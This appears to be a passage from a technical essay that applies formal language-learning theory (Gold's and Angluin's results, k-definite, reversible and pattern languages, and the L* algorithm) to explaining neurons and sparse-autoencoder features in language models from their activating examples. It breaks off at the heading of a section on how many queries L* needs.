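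A program can then print a tell-tale of any language L in the class. It prints one string of L, then searches for a language in the class that contains everything printed so far but lacks some string of L. When it finds one, it prints the missing string and searches again. If this continued forever, it would produce the infinite sequences that finite elasticity forbids, so the program prints only finitely many strings. Once it has printed the last one, every language in the class that contains all the printed strings also contains all of L. The program cannot detect when it has printed the last string, but Angluin's theorem does not require it to.

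Finite thickness implies finite elasticity, because the languages L₁, L₂, … in the definition are all different and all contain w₀. The reverse is false, because the class of all languages with exactly two strings has finite elasticity even though each string belongs to infinitely many of these languages. Neither condition is necessary for convergence, since the lists of bounded length, without L∞, are identifiable but have infinite elasticity.

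### When the last k tokens decide

A language is k-definite if the last k tokens of a string determine whether the string belongs to it. A text with fewer than k tokens counts as its own ending. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ endings of length k and 1 + V + … + Vᵏ⁻¹ shorter texts, and a language can include or exclude each one. The class of k-definite languages is therefore finite for fixed k, so it has finite thickness.

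The learner collects the endings of the activating examples and guesses the set of all texts with one of those endings. If the target is k-definite, this guess never contains a text outside the target, and it equals the target once every ending in the target has appeared.

Suppose a unit fires on "Tom" only when the previous token is "Hello".

- With k = 1, the learner sees the ending "Tom" in every example and guesses that the unit fires on every "Tom". It keeps this guess for ever, and the guess is wrong.
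- With k = 2, it sees the ending "Hello Tom" and is right after the first example that has any text before "Hello".
- With k = 3, it has to see "Hello Tom" after every possible token. For GPT-2's vocabulary that means 50,257 endings, plus the text "Hello Tom" on its own.

(With k = 2, the two-token text "Hello Tom" would work as well as the first example.) Setting k too large only slows the learner down, but setting it too small leads it to a wrong answer that fits all the data. Activating examples can't reveal the error at k = 1, because they all end in "Tom". A single text that doesn't activate the neuron, such as "Dear Tom", would reveal it.

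The same thing can happen with any class that contains the set of all texts. That set fits whatever examples arrive, so positive examples can never rule out the class. The class of k-definite languages contains this set, as do the classes of testable and reversible languages described below. A class without it can be ruled out by positive examples. For instance, if a researcher assumes that a unit fires only on lists of at most ten items, a list of eleven items that activates it refutes the assumption.

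Positive examples cannot identify every k-definite language if k is left open. Any finite language is k-definite for every k greater than the length of its longest string, since all longer strings are outside it. The class therefore contains every finite language as well as infinite ones such as "all texts that end in Tom", and Gold's theorem applies again. Setting k to the length of the context window does not help, because the class then contains every possible firing set.

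### Testable and reversible languages

Whether a text belongs to a k-testable language, in the strict sense used here, depends on short windows throughout the text, rather than only on the last k tokens as in a definite language. Three lists define the language: the permitted openings of k − 1 tokens, the permitted closings of k − 1 tokens, and the permitted runs of k tokens. A learner fills these lists with the openings, closings and runs it finds in the examples. With k = 2, the single example "a b a b" gives the opening a, the closing b, and the pairs "a b" and "b a". From these, the learner guesses the infinite language "a b", "a b a b", "a b a b a b" and so on. For fixed k there are again only finitely many possible lists, so the class is finite and the learner converges.

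These lists cannot require a token to occur somewhere in a text, though they can forbid one throughout. They therefore cannot describe some real units. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small. One feature in the first layer activates on "then" when "If" has occurred earlier, a pattern they call a skip-gram. Let x be some other word. The activating texts "If x x then" and "x If then" supply the opening x, the closing "then", and the pairs "x x" and "x then". The 2-testable learner therefore also accepts "x x then", which contains no "If". A learner with a larger window has the same problem when the gaps between "If" and "then" are longer.

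Reversible languages, which Angluin introduced in *Inference of Reversible Languages* (1982), allow memory over unlimited distances. Berwick and Pilato explain the definition in *Learning Syntax by Automata Induction* (1987) using tails. A tail of a prefix is anything that can follow it to complete a string of the language. A regular language is k-reversible if, whenever two prefixes have the same last k words and share one tail, they share all their tails. When k = 0, the prefixes only need to share one tail. Angluin's paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds the smallest k-reversible language containing a given set of examples. For each fixed k, the algorithm identifies the class in the limit from positive data.

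The algorithm starts with a tree that has one state for every prefix of the examples, and then merges states. For a unit with the activating texts "Hello Tom", "Hi Tom" and "Hello Anna", and with k = 0, it works like this:

1. The tree has six states: the start, "Hello", "Hi", and one accepting state for each complete text.
2. The three accepting states share the empty tail, so the algorithm merges them into one.
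3. The states for "Hello" and "Hi" now both lead to this accepting state on the token "Tom". They share a tail, so the algorithm merges them too.
4. Three states remain, and the automaton also accepts "Hi Anna".

With k = 1, the algorithm keeps "Hello" and "Hi" separate because they are different words, and its guess contains only the three examples. Berwick and Pilato note that a larger k makes the inference more conservative. They used the method to learn the order of English auxiliary verbs, as in "could have been taking", from collections of roughly 100 to 500 sentence types. The running time grows with k times the cube of the number of examples. A related rule about phrases that share a context on both sides works for the substitutable languages, some of which are context-free.

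Every k-definite language is k-reversible, since prefixes with the same last k tokens have the same tails. But some k-reversible languages can't be recognized from a fixed window of recent tokens. For example, a unit that fires whenever the text so far contains an odd number of quotation marks has a 0-reversible firing set. Its automaton has two states and switches between them at each quotation mark.

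The "If … then" feature still falls outside the class for every k. A prefix of k copies of x and the same prefix with "If" in front end in the same k words. Adding "If then" to either prefix gives an activating text, but adding "then" alone gives one only if the prefix starts with "If". From these activating texts, a k-reversible learner wrongly infers that k copies of x followed by "then" also activate the neuron, and no later activating example can correct the error.

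As before, positive examples are not enough if k is left open, because every finite language is k-reversible for some k. According to Angluin, a learner that also receives negative examples can identify the class of all reversible languages.

### Patterns with variables

A pattern is a string of fixed tokens and variables, and its language is the set of all strings formed by replacing each variable with a non-empty string. If a variable occurs more than once, every occurrence gets the same replacement. The pattern "x If y then" describes the skip-gram above, except that it requires at least one token before "If" and at least one between "If" and "then".

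A pattern that repeats a variable can describe a unit that responds to repetition. *Neuron to Graph* describes a neuron that appears to fire on a wide variety of tokens when they belong to a repeated sequence such as "ab … ab". A simpler unit would fire on any token that has already occurred. The pattern "x y z y" describes this unit, except for a few very short or adjacent repeats. A finite automaton for the same set must track which tokens have occurred, so with GPT-2's vocabulary it needs at least 2⁵⁰²⁵⁷ states.

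Pattern languages have finite thickness. Since every variable stands for at least one token, a pattern cannot be longer than any string it describes, so a given string fits only finitely many patterns, up to renaming of the variables. Positive examples are therefore enough to identify any pattern language. This proof fails if variables can be empty. Lange and colleagues recount that researchers did not know for many years whether the class remains learnable in that case. Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not learnable for several alphabet sizes.

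A single pattern cannot express alternatives. Suppose a unit fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't". A learner restricted to single patterns has to find one that covers both cases, such as "x y stop", which also covers "please now stop". The obvious remedy is to allow a union of several patterns.

### Units with several unrelated meanings

If a neuron has several unrelated meanings, the set of texts that activate it is naturally described as a union of smaller sets, one for each meaning. For example, one neuron in *Neuron to Graph* fires on a Dutch phrase with "de betrokken", on variations of the English "a fun, over the top", and on the Swedish "kollegers berättigade".

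Wright proved that if a class of languages has finite elasticity, then for any fixed m, so does the class of all unions of at most m of its languages. The case m = 2 can be proved briefly with Ramsey's theorem. Suppose the unions had infinite elasticity. Then there are strings w₀, w₁, … and unions Aₙ ∪ Bₙ such that each union contains all the earlier strings but not wₙ. For every pair i < n, the string wᵢ lies in Aₙ or in Bₙ, so label the pair A or B accordingly. Ramsey's theorem guarantees an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same label, say A. For each n in that set, Aₙ contains every earlier string whose index is in the set, but not wₙ, so the original class has infinite elasticity, which contradicts the assumption.

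Positive examples identify a unit's firing set if the unit has at most three meanings and each meaning is a pattern. The limit of three helps because it forces the learner to generalise. With forty different excerpts, for example, at least one of the three patterns must cover fourteen or more.

Without a bound on the number of meanings, a learner can treat every excerpt as a separate meaning. In an example from Lange and colleagues, a class contains the set of all strings and, for each string, the language with only that string in it. Every string belongs to just two of these languages, so the class has finite thickness. But its finite unions include every finite language as well as the set of all strings, and Gold's theorem shows that such a class cannot be identified from positive examples. Unbounded unions of patterns cannot be identified for the same reason, because a pattern without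 variables describes a single string and the pattern "x" describes every non-empty one. For fixed k, however, a union of k-definite languages is again k-definite, so the number of meanings does not matter.

The activating examples do not supply the bound on the number of patterns. If a researcher allows three patterns and the unit has four meanings, the learner has to cover two of them with one broader pattern, and no activating example will contradict it. Sparse autoencoders can be seen as an attempt to make the bound one by finding features that each have a single meaning, but they do not always succeed. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) compares autoencoders with different sparsity settings and reports that the strictest forced several reasoning concepts into the same feature. Automatically extracted token patterns also predicted the features'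 activity less well at that setting.

### Neuron2Graph

The patterns in that comparison came from Neuron2Graph, a method from 2023 that builds a small predictor for each unit. *Neuron to Graph* applies it to a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, the method takes ten of the twenty texts with the highest activations and processes them in four steps:

1. **Pruning.** Starting at the token with the highest activation, the method adds earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its value in the full text. It discards everything further to the left.
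2. **Saliency.** It replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token and measures how far the activation falls. Tokens that make little difference become wildcards.
3. **Substitution.** A second language model, DistilBERT, proposes replacements for the important tokens. The method runs each new text through the original model and keeps it if the activation is still at least half as high.
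4. **Construction.** It stores the results in a trie, a tree that it reads backwards from the activating token. Each path is a short sequence of tokens and wildcards.

The first three steps all run chosen texts through the model, so they are membership queries, and the method does not learn from positive examples alone. The queries are slightly looser than those in the theory because the threshold varies, with each example's cut-off set at half its own activation.

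A trie describes the set of all texts that end in one of finitely many phrases. Such a set is definite, with k equal to the length of the longest phrase. The method does not fix k in advance, but Gold's theorem does not apply because the class contains no non-empty finite sets. If texts can have any length, adding text before a member of a set always gives another member. The phrases alone form a tell-tale. For the unit that fires on "Tom" after "Hello", any set in the class that contains the two-token text "Hello Tom" must contain every text with that ending. A corpus will seldom contain "Hello Tom" as a complete text, but pruning creates it. The activation is low for "Tom" and high for "Hello Tom", so two runs of the model are enough to find k = 2.

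This works only if earlier text can never switch the unit off. Friedman and colleagues found many cases where it does. One feature in GPT-2 small activates on "com" after "://", at the end of web addresses, but the token "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. They call this an absence rule and report such rules in over a quarter of features even in the first layer. They confirmed the effect by putting one to four copies of a suppressing token in front of texts that activated a feature. The average activation fell as the number of copies rose. Pruning only removes text from the left, so it cannot detect such a rule.

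The test in *Neuron to Graph* uses the other ten texts. A token counts as a firing if its activation is above half the highest value in the training data. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, recall is the share of real firings that the method predicts, and F1 combines the two. The two comparison methods are learners for definite languages. One stores every token on which the neuron fired (k = 1), and the other also stores the five tokens before each one (k = 6).

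| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neuron2Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0 | Token lookup (k = 1) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 0 | Sequence lookup (k = 6) | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Neuron2Graph | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 5 | Token lookup (k = 1) | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 5 | Sequence lookup (k = 6) | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The lookups fail as the theory predicts. With k = 1 the guess is too broad, which lowers precision, and with k = 6 the examples contain only a small fraction of the endings the learner needs. Neuron2Graph gets the best F1 in every layer by choosing the length of each phrase separately, but most of its predicted firings in the last layer are still wrong. The test texts are all among those that activate the neuron most strongly, so the figures give little information about false alarms on ordinary text.

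The graph that a researcher sees is also broader than the predictor behind it. The trie counts wildcards, so a context word has to appear at an exact distance from the activating token, but the graph leaves the wildcards out. For example, one neuron in the fifth layer responds after "category: reptiles" when "idae" has occurred at a variable distance. Its graph suggests that any distance will do, which is closer to the neuron's behaviour than the exact-distance rule that the test scored.

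OpenAI's version of the method, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, starts from up to 16 randomly chosen activations instead of the strongest ones. It also inserts a padding token at the start of the text to check whether absolute position matters. The results vary greatly between features. One explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. The team chose the method because it takes little compute, and said that it captures only very simple patterns. It cannot express skip-grams with gaps of any length, rules that require a token to be absent, or counting. Friedman and colleagues show an example of counting in a first-layer feature that tends to activate more strongly when "games" has occurred several times.

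### Semantic regexes

Exact tokens are a poor way to describe a unit that responds to a topic. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces them with a small formal language in which some parts match by meaning. It has three basic elements:

- A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color".
- A lexeme matches a word in all its forms, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches anything in a category, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue".

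Modifiers combine these elements in sequence or as alternatives, and a context modifier restricts a match to a subject such as politics. The only quantifier makes an element optional. The language lacks the star that regular expressions usually have for unlimited repetition, so a description made only of symbols matches finitely many phrases. It describes the same kind of set as a Neuron2Graph trie without wildcards.

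The language's developers examined thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added elements until the language could describe all of them. This provides evidence from outside the individual unit about which class of firing patterns to assume. The language also reflects what people noticed in activating examples, and Friedman and colleagues point out that rules based on absence or counting are hard to discover that way.

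GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored descriptions for 100 features per layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, using two different autoencoders for Gemma. On GPT-2, semantic regexes had a mean detection score of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for the better of two natural-language methods and 0.79 for the other, which follows the 2023 format. The paper describes semantic regexes as on a par with natural language. This fits their scores when a model used the descriptions to write new activating texts, but on detection and fuzzing they were 5 to 9 percentage points behind the better method on all three autoencoders.

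Semantic regexes are shorter than natural-language descriptions, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better natural-language method and 55 for the other. When the explainer received different samples of activating examples for the same feature, it wrote the identical semantic regex 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the better natural-language method and 12.2% for the other. Identification in the limit would require the described set to stop changing as examples accumulate. Identical wording is only indirect evidence of that, because two different expressions can describe the same set.

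The study also tested whether people could use the descriptions. Twenty-four AI experts from the same institution each read six descriptions and tried to write, for each, three phrases that would activate the feature and a near miss that would not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. On 9 of the 12 features, participants did at least as well with semantic regexes as with natural-language descriptions. For a feature that responds to "p.m." after a time, every participant who read the semantic regex included "p.m.", while one who read the natural-language description took it to mean any time in the evening. The researchers had chosen features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study measured how well people understood accurate descriptions, not how often the explainer produces them.

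The formal part of the language has no unlimited repetition, so it cannot express a count of earlier tokens or the depth of a nested list. It also has no negation, so it cannot directly state an absence rule. But the text inside a field or a context is ordinary English, so an explainer could write a field such as "web addresses that do not mention Twitter". Which strings a description covers therefore depends on the model or person reading it, and the class has no definite boundary. Finite thickness and finite elasticity are properties of definite collections of sets, so neither applies until someone fixes the meaning of every field and context.

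A description can also include any number of alternatives. This works well for features with a few meanings, and one description in the paper combines clothing with the name Ernest. For features with many entangled meanings, the explainer tends to produce long lists of unrelated symbols, much as a learner allowed unlimited unions can list its examples.

A field can be too broad without the activating examples showing it. The explainer described one feature with the field "musician", although the feature responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Every activating example fits that description. The word "guitarist" fits it too, but the feature does not respond strongly to it, and a researcher would have to run the word through the model to find that out.

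## What the top activating examples leave out

The convergence results so far assume, as Gold did, that every string in the firing set eventually appears in the data. An explainer usually gets only a fixed-length list of examples, which favours the strongest activations and comes from a corpus where many combinations of words never occur. Any of these limits can lead to a wrong explanation, even when the firing set belongs to a class that could be identified from complete positive data.

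### Lists that stay short

A learner in Gold's setting sees more of the target over time, but an explainer with a top-20 list always has 20 examples, because running the model on more text replaces entries without adding any. Suppose a researcher knows that a unit's firing depends only on the last token. If the unit fires on 21 different tokens, every tell-tale of its firing set has at least 21 strings, one for each token, so a list of 20 strings cannot contain a tell-tale, however large the corpus is.

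A longer list solves this only if the unit fires often enough to fill it. In the SAE with 131,000 features that Paulo and colleagues examined, 30% of features fired at most 200 times in ten million tokens. The share that never fired fell from 15% to 5% when the passages were as long as those used to train the SAE, and to 1% on a corpus closer to the training data. An empty list may therefore be due more to the corpus than to the unit.

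### Two units with the same top 20

Selection by strength can hide most of what a unit responds to. Consider two invented units and a corpus with these counts:

| The text ends in | Occurrences | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop" | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" after any other word | 2,000 | 3 | 0 |
| "don't" and a verb other than "stop" | 5,000 | 0 | 3 |
| anything else | the rest | 0 | 0 |

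Unit A responds to the word "stop", and unit B responds to verbs after "don't". Their top 20 and top 50 examples are the same if ties are broken in the same way, but they share none of their 7,000 weaker activations.

With a threshold of 5, units A and B fire on the same inputs, and "fires on 'don't stop'" correctly explains both. With a threshold of 2, that explanation covers 2.4% of unit A's firings in the corpus and 1% of unit B's. Whether either unit fires depends only on the last two tokens, so complete positive data would identify either unit's firing set.

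Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI's explainer did better with highly activating texts than with random ones, which was a practical reason to use the strongest examples. But neurons fire rarely, so most random texts contain little to explain. Sampling randomly from only the texts on which a unit fires would avoid this problem. For unit A, about 39 out of 40 texts in such a sample would end in "stop" after some word other than "don't".

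### What a maximum and a minimum reveal

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved a general result about extreme activations. They studied feature visualisation, in which researchers optimise an image to activate a unit of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible.

In their theorem, an input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, such as the pixels of an image. The unit is a function f that assigns each input an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives the user an input where f is lowest, an input where f is highest, and the values f_min and f_max at those inputs. The user may then apply any rule D to predict f at every other input.

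One very simple rule is to predict the value halfway between f_min and f_max everywhere. It is never wrong by more than half the range. Theorem 1 shows that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every function f in the class, the same class contains a function f′ with the same four facts for which

largest error of D on f′ ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2.

This holds for the class of all functions, for functions that neural networks compute, for networks that minimise their expected error on some data distribution, for piecewise affine functions (made of straight pieces), and for monotonic functions.

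The proof needs only two functions. Take d = 1, and suppose the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1.

- The first function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1.
- The second rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there.

At x = 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both are monotonic and piecewise affine, and a neural network can compute either exactly. Each has a flat stretch at its maximum or minimum, so the proof assumes that the visualisation reports the same point for both. So the user cannot even tell whether f(0.5) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

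Stronger assumptions about f help less than one might expect:

| What the user knows about f | Error that no rule can rule out, as a share of f_max − f_min |
|---|---|
| It belongs to one of the five classes above | 1/2 |
| It is convex | 1/4 |
| It is affine, with two inputs | 1/2 for some positions of the extreme points |
| It is affine, with one input | 0 |
| It is constant | 0 |

Prediction succeeds in the last two cases because two points determine a straight line. With two inputs, two points no longer determine a linear function. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they equal 0.9 and 0.1. Knowing a limit on how steeply f can change helps only if the limit is tight.

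### From images to ranked lists of texts

The theorem covers continuous inputs and exactly two extreme points, so it does not directly apply to a ranked list of texts, which has discrete inputs and perhaps twenty or forty points. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to lists of the most activating dataset samples, because two simple functions can share their top five or ten maxima and still behave very differently near those maxima. They do not prove this extension separately.

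The proof is easier for unrestricted functions on strings, because similar texts need not have similar activations. Suppose activations are never negative, and a list contains the n texts in a corpus with the highest activations, the lowest of which is t. Every other text in the corpus could then have any activation from 0 to t. Predicting t/2 for each of them gives an error of at most t/2, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error. The list therefore provides an upper limit for the rest of the corpus, but for units A and B that limit is 10, which doesn't help.

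Excerpts in a list of top activating examples often show the neuron's activations on the tokens around the peak. This gives some information about weaker activations, but only those that occur near a strong one.

The theorem covers all functions, and it is harder to show that the same problem arises among the functions that trained language models compute. Nobody has shown that a typical transformer contains pairs like A and B. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce, but leave open how often it does. In an experiment they discuss, people who had seen visualisations of a unit did better than chance at choosing which of two images activated it strongly. This is consistent with the theorem, because people's expectations may fit the units that training happens to produce. The test was also easier than the task in the theorem,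 because one image had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

As with Gold's theorem, success depends on knowing something about the class of functions in advance.

### Patterns that come from the corpus

Even a complete list of a unit's firings in a corpus would reflect which texts people happened to write. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) studied a small language model trained on image captions. They compared the five-word sequence in the corpus that most activated a unit with one they constructed by optimisation. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the top corpus sequence was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimised sequence mixed words about horses and motorcycles and reached 13.32. The corpus search had suggested a unit for horse racing and understated how strongly the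 unit could activate.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes the same problem across several corpora in BERT, an earlier transformer from Google. The sentences that most activated one neuron were song titles in one corpus and descriptions of dated events in another, and they fit a third pattern in another corpus. Anyone who had used only one corpus would have found a single, convincing explanation.

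Random directions in BERT's activation space looked as meaningful as its neurons. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* attributes this apparent meaning partly to the geometry of that space and partly to common corpora, which cover only narrow slices of possible English. Related sentences tend to lie close together in the space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, whether or not the model uses that direction. A coherent list of top 20 examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning.

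More recent results on SAE features support the same conclusion, although they are harder to interpret. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the explanations of about 250 features per experiment in each of two language models, using four corpora. Stable differences between features accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 41% in the other when the corpus changed, and for 18% and 7%, respectively, when only the random draw of examples changed.

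Some features may be specific to one kind of text, such as computer code, but that does not easily explain why scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. Sampling noise probably explains part of the disagreement, since each corpus sample had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, and a rare feature fires only a few times in so little text. The explanations stayed similar by automatic measures, so the disagreement is less direct evidence of changing patterns than the BERT study's results.

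### Descriptions that are too broad

Selecting examples by strength tends to make explanations too narrow, as with "don't stop" for unit A, while leaving out negative examples tends to make them too broad. A common way to check an explanation is to show people the top examples and ask whether the explanation fits them. The explanation "any text" would get a perfect score on this check because, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows, the check measures only recall, using the top examples in place of all the unit's firings.

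*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that explanations based on top activating examples can look convincing while having poor precision, and that the problem gets worse as larger SAEs produce more specific features. An explanation of a feature for "don't stop" in one particular kind of sentence can be too broad in more ways than an explanation of a feature for "stop".

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) checked for this error in its own features. The paper describes a detector of AI-written text built from SAE features with written descriptions, so that people could inspect the reasons for each decision. For some of the features, the researchers had language models turn the description into a regular expression, then compared its matches with where the feature actually fired. About half of the descriptions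 were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%. The rest were too broad to varying degrees.

This check was informal, and the paper does not report how many features it covered. Features that fire on particular words or punctuation are easier to write as regular expressions than features for a topic, so the proportion may not hold for SAE features in general.

Dugan and colleagues gave the explainer more than the top examples. They divided the texts into bins by the feature's highest activation in each, added a bin of inactive texts, and showed the explainer ten texts drawn from across the bins. Many descriptions were still too broad. One of their examples is a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the corpus only after "Hello", no text there can show that "Hello" is required, and a description that omits "Hello" will get a perfect score when tested on the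 same corpus.

### Whether weak activations matter

One reply is that the strongest activations matter most to the model, so an explanation should focus on them. An SAE feature adds its direction to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, so unit A contributes over three times as much at a token where it is at 10 as at one where it is at 3. Weak activations may also be partly noise. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, do not yet fit a single meaning.

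An experiment in the same paper supports the reply less than it seems to. The researchers trained an SAE to use a fixed number of features per token, then kept only the few with the largest activations. The reconstruction improved steadily as they restored more features in order of activation size, so the largest ones already gave a usable approximation. This ranks different features at the same token, while a top-20 list ranks the same feature's activations across different texts, so an activation that is weak for its feature can still be one of the largest at its token.

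Weak activations can also add up to more than strong ones because they are more frequent. Unit A's 50 strong activations total 500, while its 2,000 weak ones total 6,000. Squaring each activation gives more weight to the strong ones, but the weak ones still make up 78% of the total. How much the weak activations affect the model's output depends on what later layers do with them, which neither sum measures.

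A researcher can choose a high activation threshold and correctly state that the unit fires above it on "don't stop". This narrow explanation leaves open what happens at lower activations. It is a mistake to drop the threshold and present the phrase as what the unit responds to.

### Sampling the whole range

Many researchers now sample weaker activations too, because explanations written from top examples alone often miss them. But Paulo and colleagues found that random samples sometimes gave explanations that fitted the strongest examples less well, and that samples spread over activation deciles could lead to explanations too broad to be informative.

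How a researcher divides the activation range also affects which examples appear. Kim and colleagues take five examples from each of four quantiles, which hold equal numbers of activations. Since 2,000 of unit A's 2,050 activations are weak, about 60% of such samples would contain no examples of "don't stop". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by adding up to ten top examples to those from the quartiles. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) instead draws its test examples from four bands of equal width between zero and a maximum recorded for the feature, so both weak and strong activations would appear for unit A.

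Image models also provide evidence that covering the whole activation range improves explanations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested five explanation methods on 200 neurons. Crowd workers marked which images contained the concept in the explanation, and the score was the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activation over all images. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. The researchers reduced this to $0.72 by sampling the most informative images more often, correcting the estimate for this uneven sampling, and combining the workers' answers statistically.

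The only method designed to fit the whole range of activations had the highest average correlation, 0.19. The others scored between 0.12 and 0.16. Oikarinen and colleagues think it probably did best because it fits the whole range, but the methods differ in many other ways. Their paper also uses automatic scoring to compare two more similar methods, one that describes only the highest activations and an extension of it that describes five bands separately. The correlation rose from 0.140 to 0.151 in one network and from 0.047 to 0.057 in the other, though the second increase is not much larger than its standard error. The extended explanations were also five times as long. Oikarinen and colleagues add that top examples may be enough for SAE features, which tend to have fewer meanings than neurons, but half of Dugan's descriptions were too broad, which suggests that top examples are not enough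 for some features.

Correcting a description that is too broad requires near misses, which are texts that fit the description but don't activate the unit. As a harder test, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 excerpts per feature in which that feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. These excerpts are more likely than random ones to be about the same subject. But they come from an existing corpus, and a corpus that never has "Tom" without "Hello" contains no near miss for that feature.

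## Learning a unit exactly by asking questions

A researcher who suspects that a unit fires on "Tom" only after "Hello" can write "Dear Tom", run the model on it and read off the activation, without having to find that text in a corpus. This is a membership query, with the model as the teacher.

In 1987 Angluin combined membership queries with equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a whole language and the teacher either confirms that it is exactly right or returns a counterexample, which may be any string on which the proposal and the target disagree. Angluin proved that a learner with both kinds of query can identify every regular language exactly. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the alphabet, the number of states in the smallest automaton for the language, and the length of the longest counterexample. The algorithm, L*, stops when the teacher confirms its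 guess, so the learner knows that it has finished, which Gold's learners in general never know.

### Prefixes that share a state

L* relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Björklund, Björklund and Martens, in *Learning Algorithms*, place at the heart of many methods for learning regular languages. Two prefixes u and v are equivalent with respect to a language L if, for every continuation w, including the empty one,

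uw is in L if and only if vw is in L.

By the theorem, L is regular if and only if its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest automaton for L then has exactly one state per class.

For example, a unit might first fire on the second occurrence of the token q, then fire on every token after it. The firing set consists of all strings with at least two q's. If x stands for any other token, the prefixes x and xxx are equivalent, because after either one the unit fires once two q's have been added. The prefixes x and q are not equivalent, because adding q to each gives xq, on which the unit does not fire, and qq, on which it does. Prefixes fall into three classes (no q, one q, and two or more), so the smallest automaton has three states.

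A single continuation can prove that two prefixes differ, but membership queries alone cannot prove that they are equivalent, because a learner cannot try every continuation. L* therefore treats prefixes as the same until it finds a continuation that separates them.

### The observation table

L* stores the answers to its membership queries in a table. Each row is labeled with a prefix and each column with a continuation, and the entry is 1 if the unit fires on the prefix followed by the continuation. The prefixes in the upper part are candidate states. The lower part contains every one-token extension of these prefixes that isn't already in the upper part, and its rows show where the transitions lead.

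Before the learner can build an automaton, the table has to meet two conditions:

- It is closed if every row in the lower part is identical to some row in the upper part. If one is not, a transition leads to a state that the learner has not yet included, so the learner moves that prefix to the upper part.
- It is consistent if any two upper prefixes with identical rows still have identical rows after the same token is added to both. If they do not, one state would need two different transitions on the same token. The learner then adds a column for a continuation that separates the two prefixes.

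Once the table is closed and consistent, each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state. The row of the empty string, written ε, is the start state. A state accepts if its entry under the empty continuation is 1. Token a leads from the row of u to the row of ua. The learner submits this automaton as an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the upper part and continues.

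### A worked example

For the unit that fires from the second q onward, the learner starts with ε as the only upper prefix and the only continuation. It asks about ε, q and x.

| Part | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 0 |
| Lower | q | 0 |
| Lower | x | 0 |

The table is closed and consistent, so it gives a one-state automaton that never accepts. The corresponding explanation would be "the unit never fires". If the teacher returns the counterexample qq, the learner adds q and qq to the upper part of the table and fills in the new rows.

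| Part | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 0 |
| Upper | q | 0 |
| Upper | qq | 1 |
| Lower | x | 0 |
| Lower | qx | 0 |
| Lower | qqq | 1 |
| Lower | qqx | 1 |

This table is closed because both possible rows, 0 and 1, occur in the upper part. It is not consistent, because ε and q have identical rows but appending q to each gives q, with entry 0, and qq, with entry 1. The continuation q separates the two prefixes, so the learner adds q as a column.

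| Part | Prefix | ε | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | q | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | qq | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | x | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | qx | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | qqq | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | qqx | 1 | 1 |

The three upper rows are now all different, so the table is consistent, and every lower row matches one of them. The automaton has these transitions:

| State | On q | On x | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
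| ε (no q yet) | q | ε | no |
| q (one q) | qq | q | no |
| qq (two or more) | qq | qq | yes |

The teacher confirms it. The learner has used two equivalence queries and asked about 11 different strings. Each run also labels every prefix of its text, so four runs (on qqqq, qqxq, qxq and xq) would supply all 11 answers.

### How many queries L* needs

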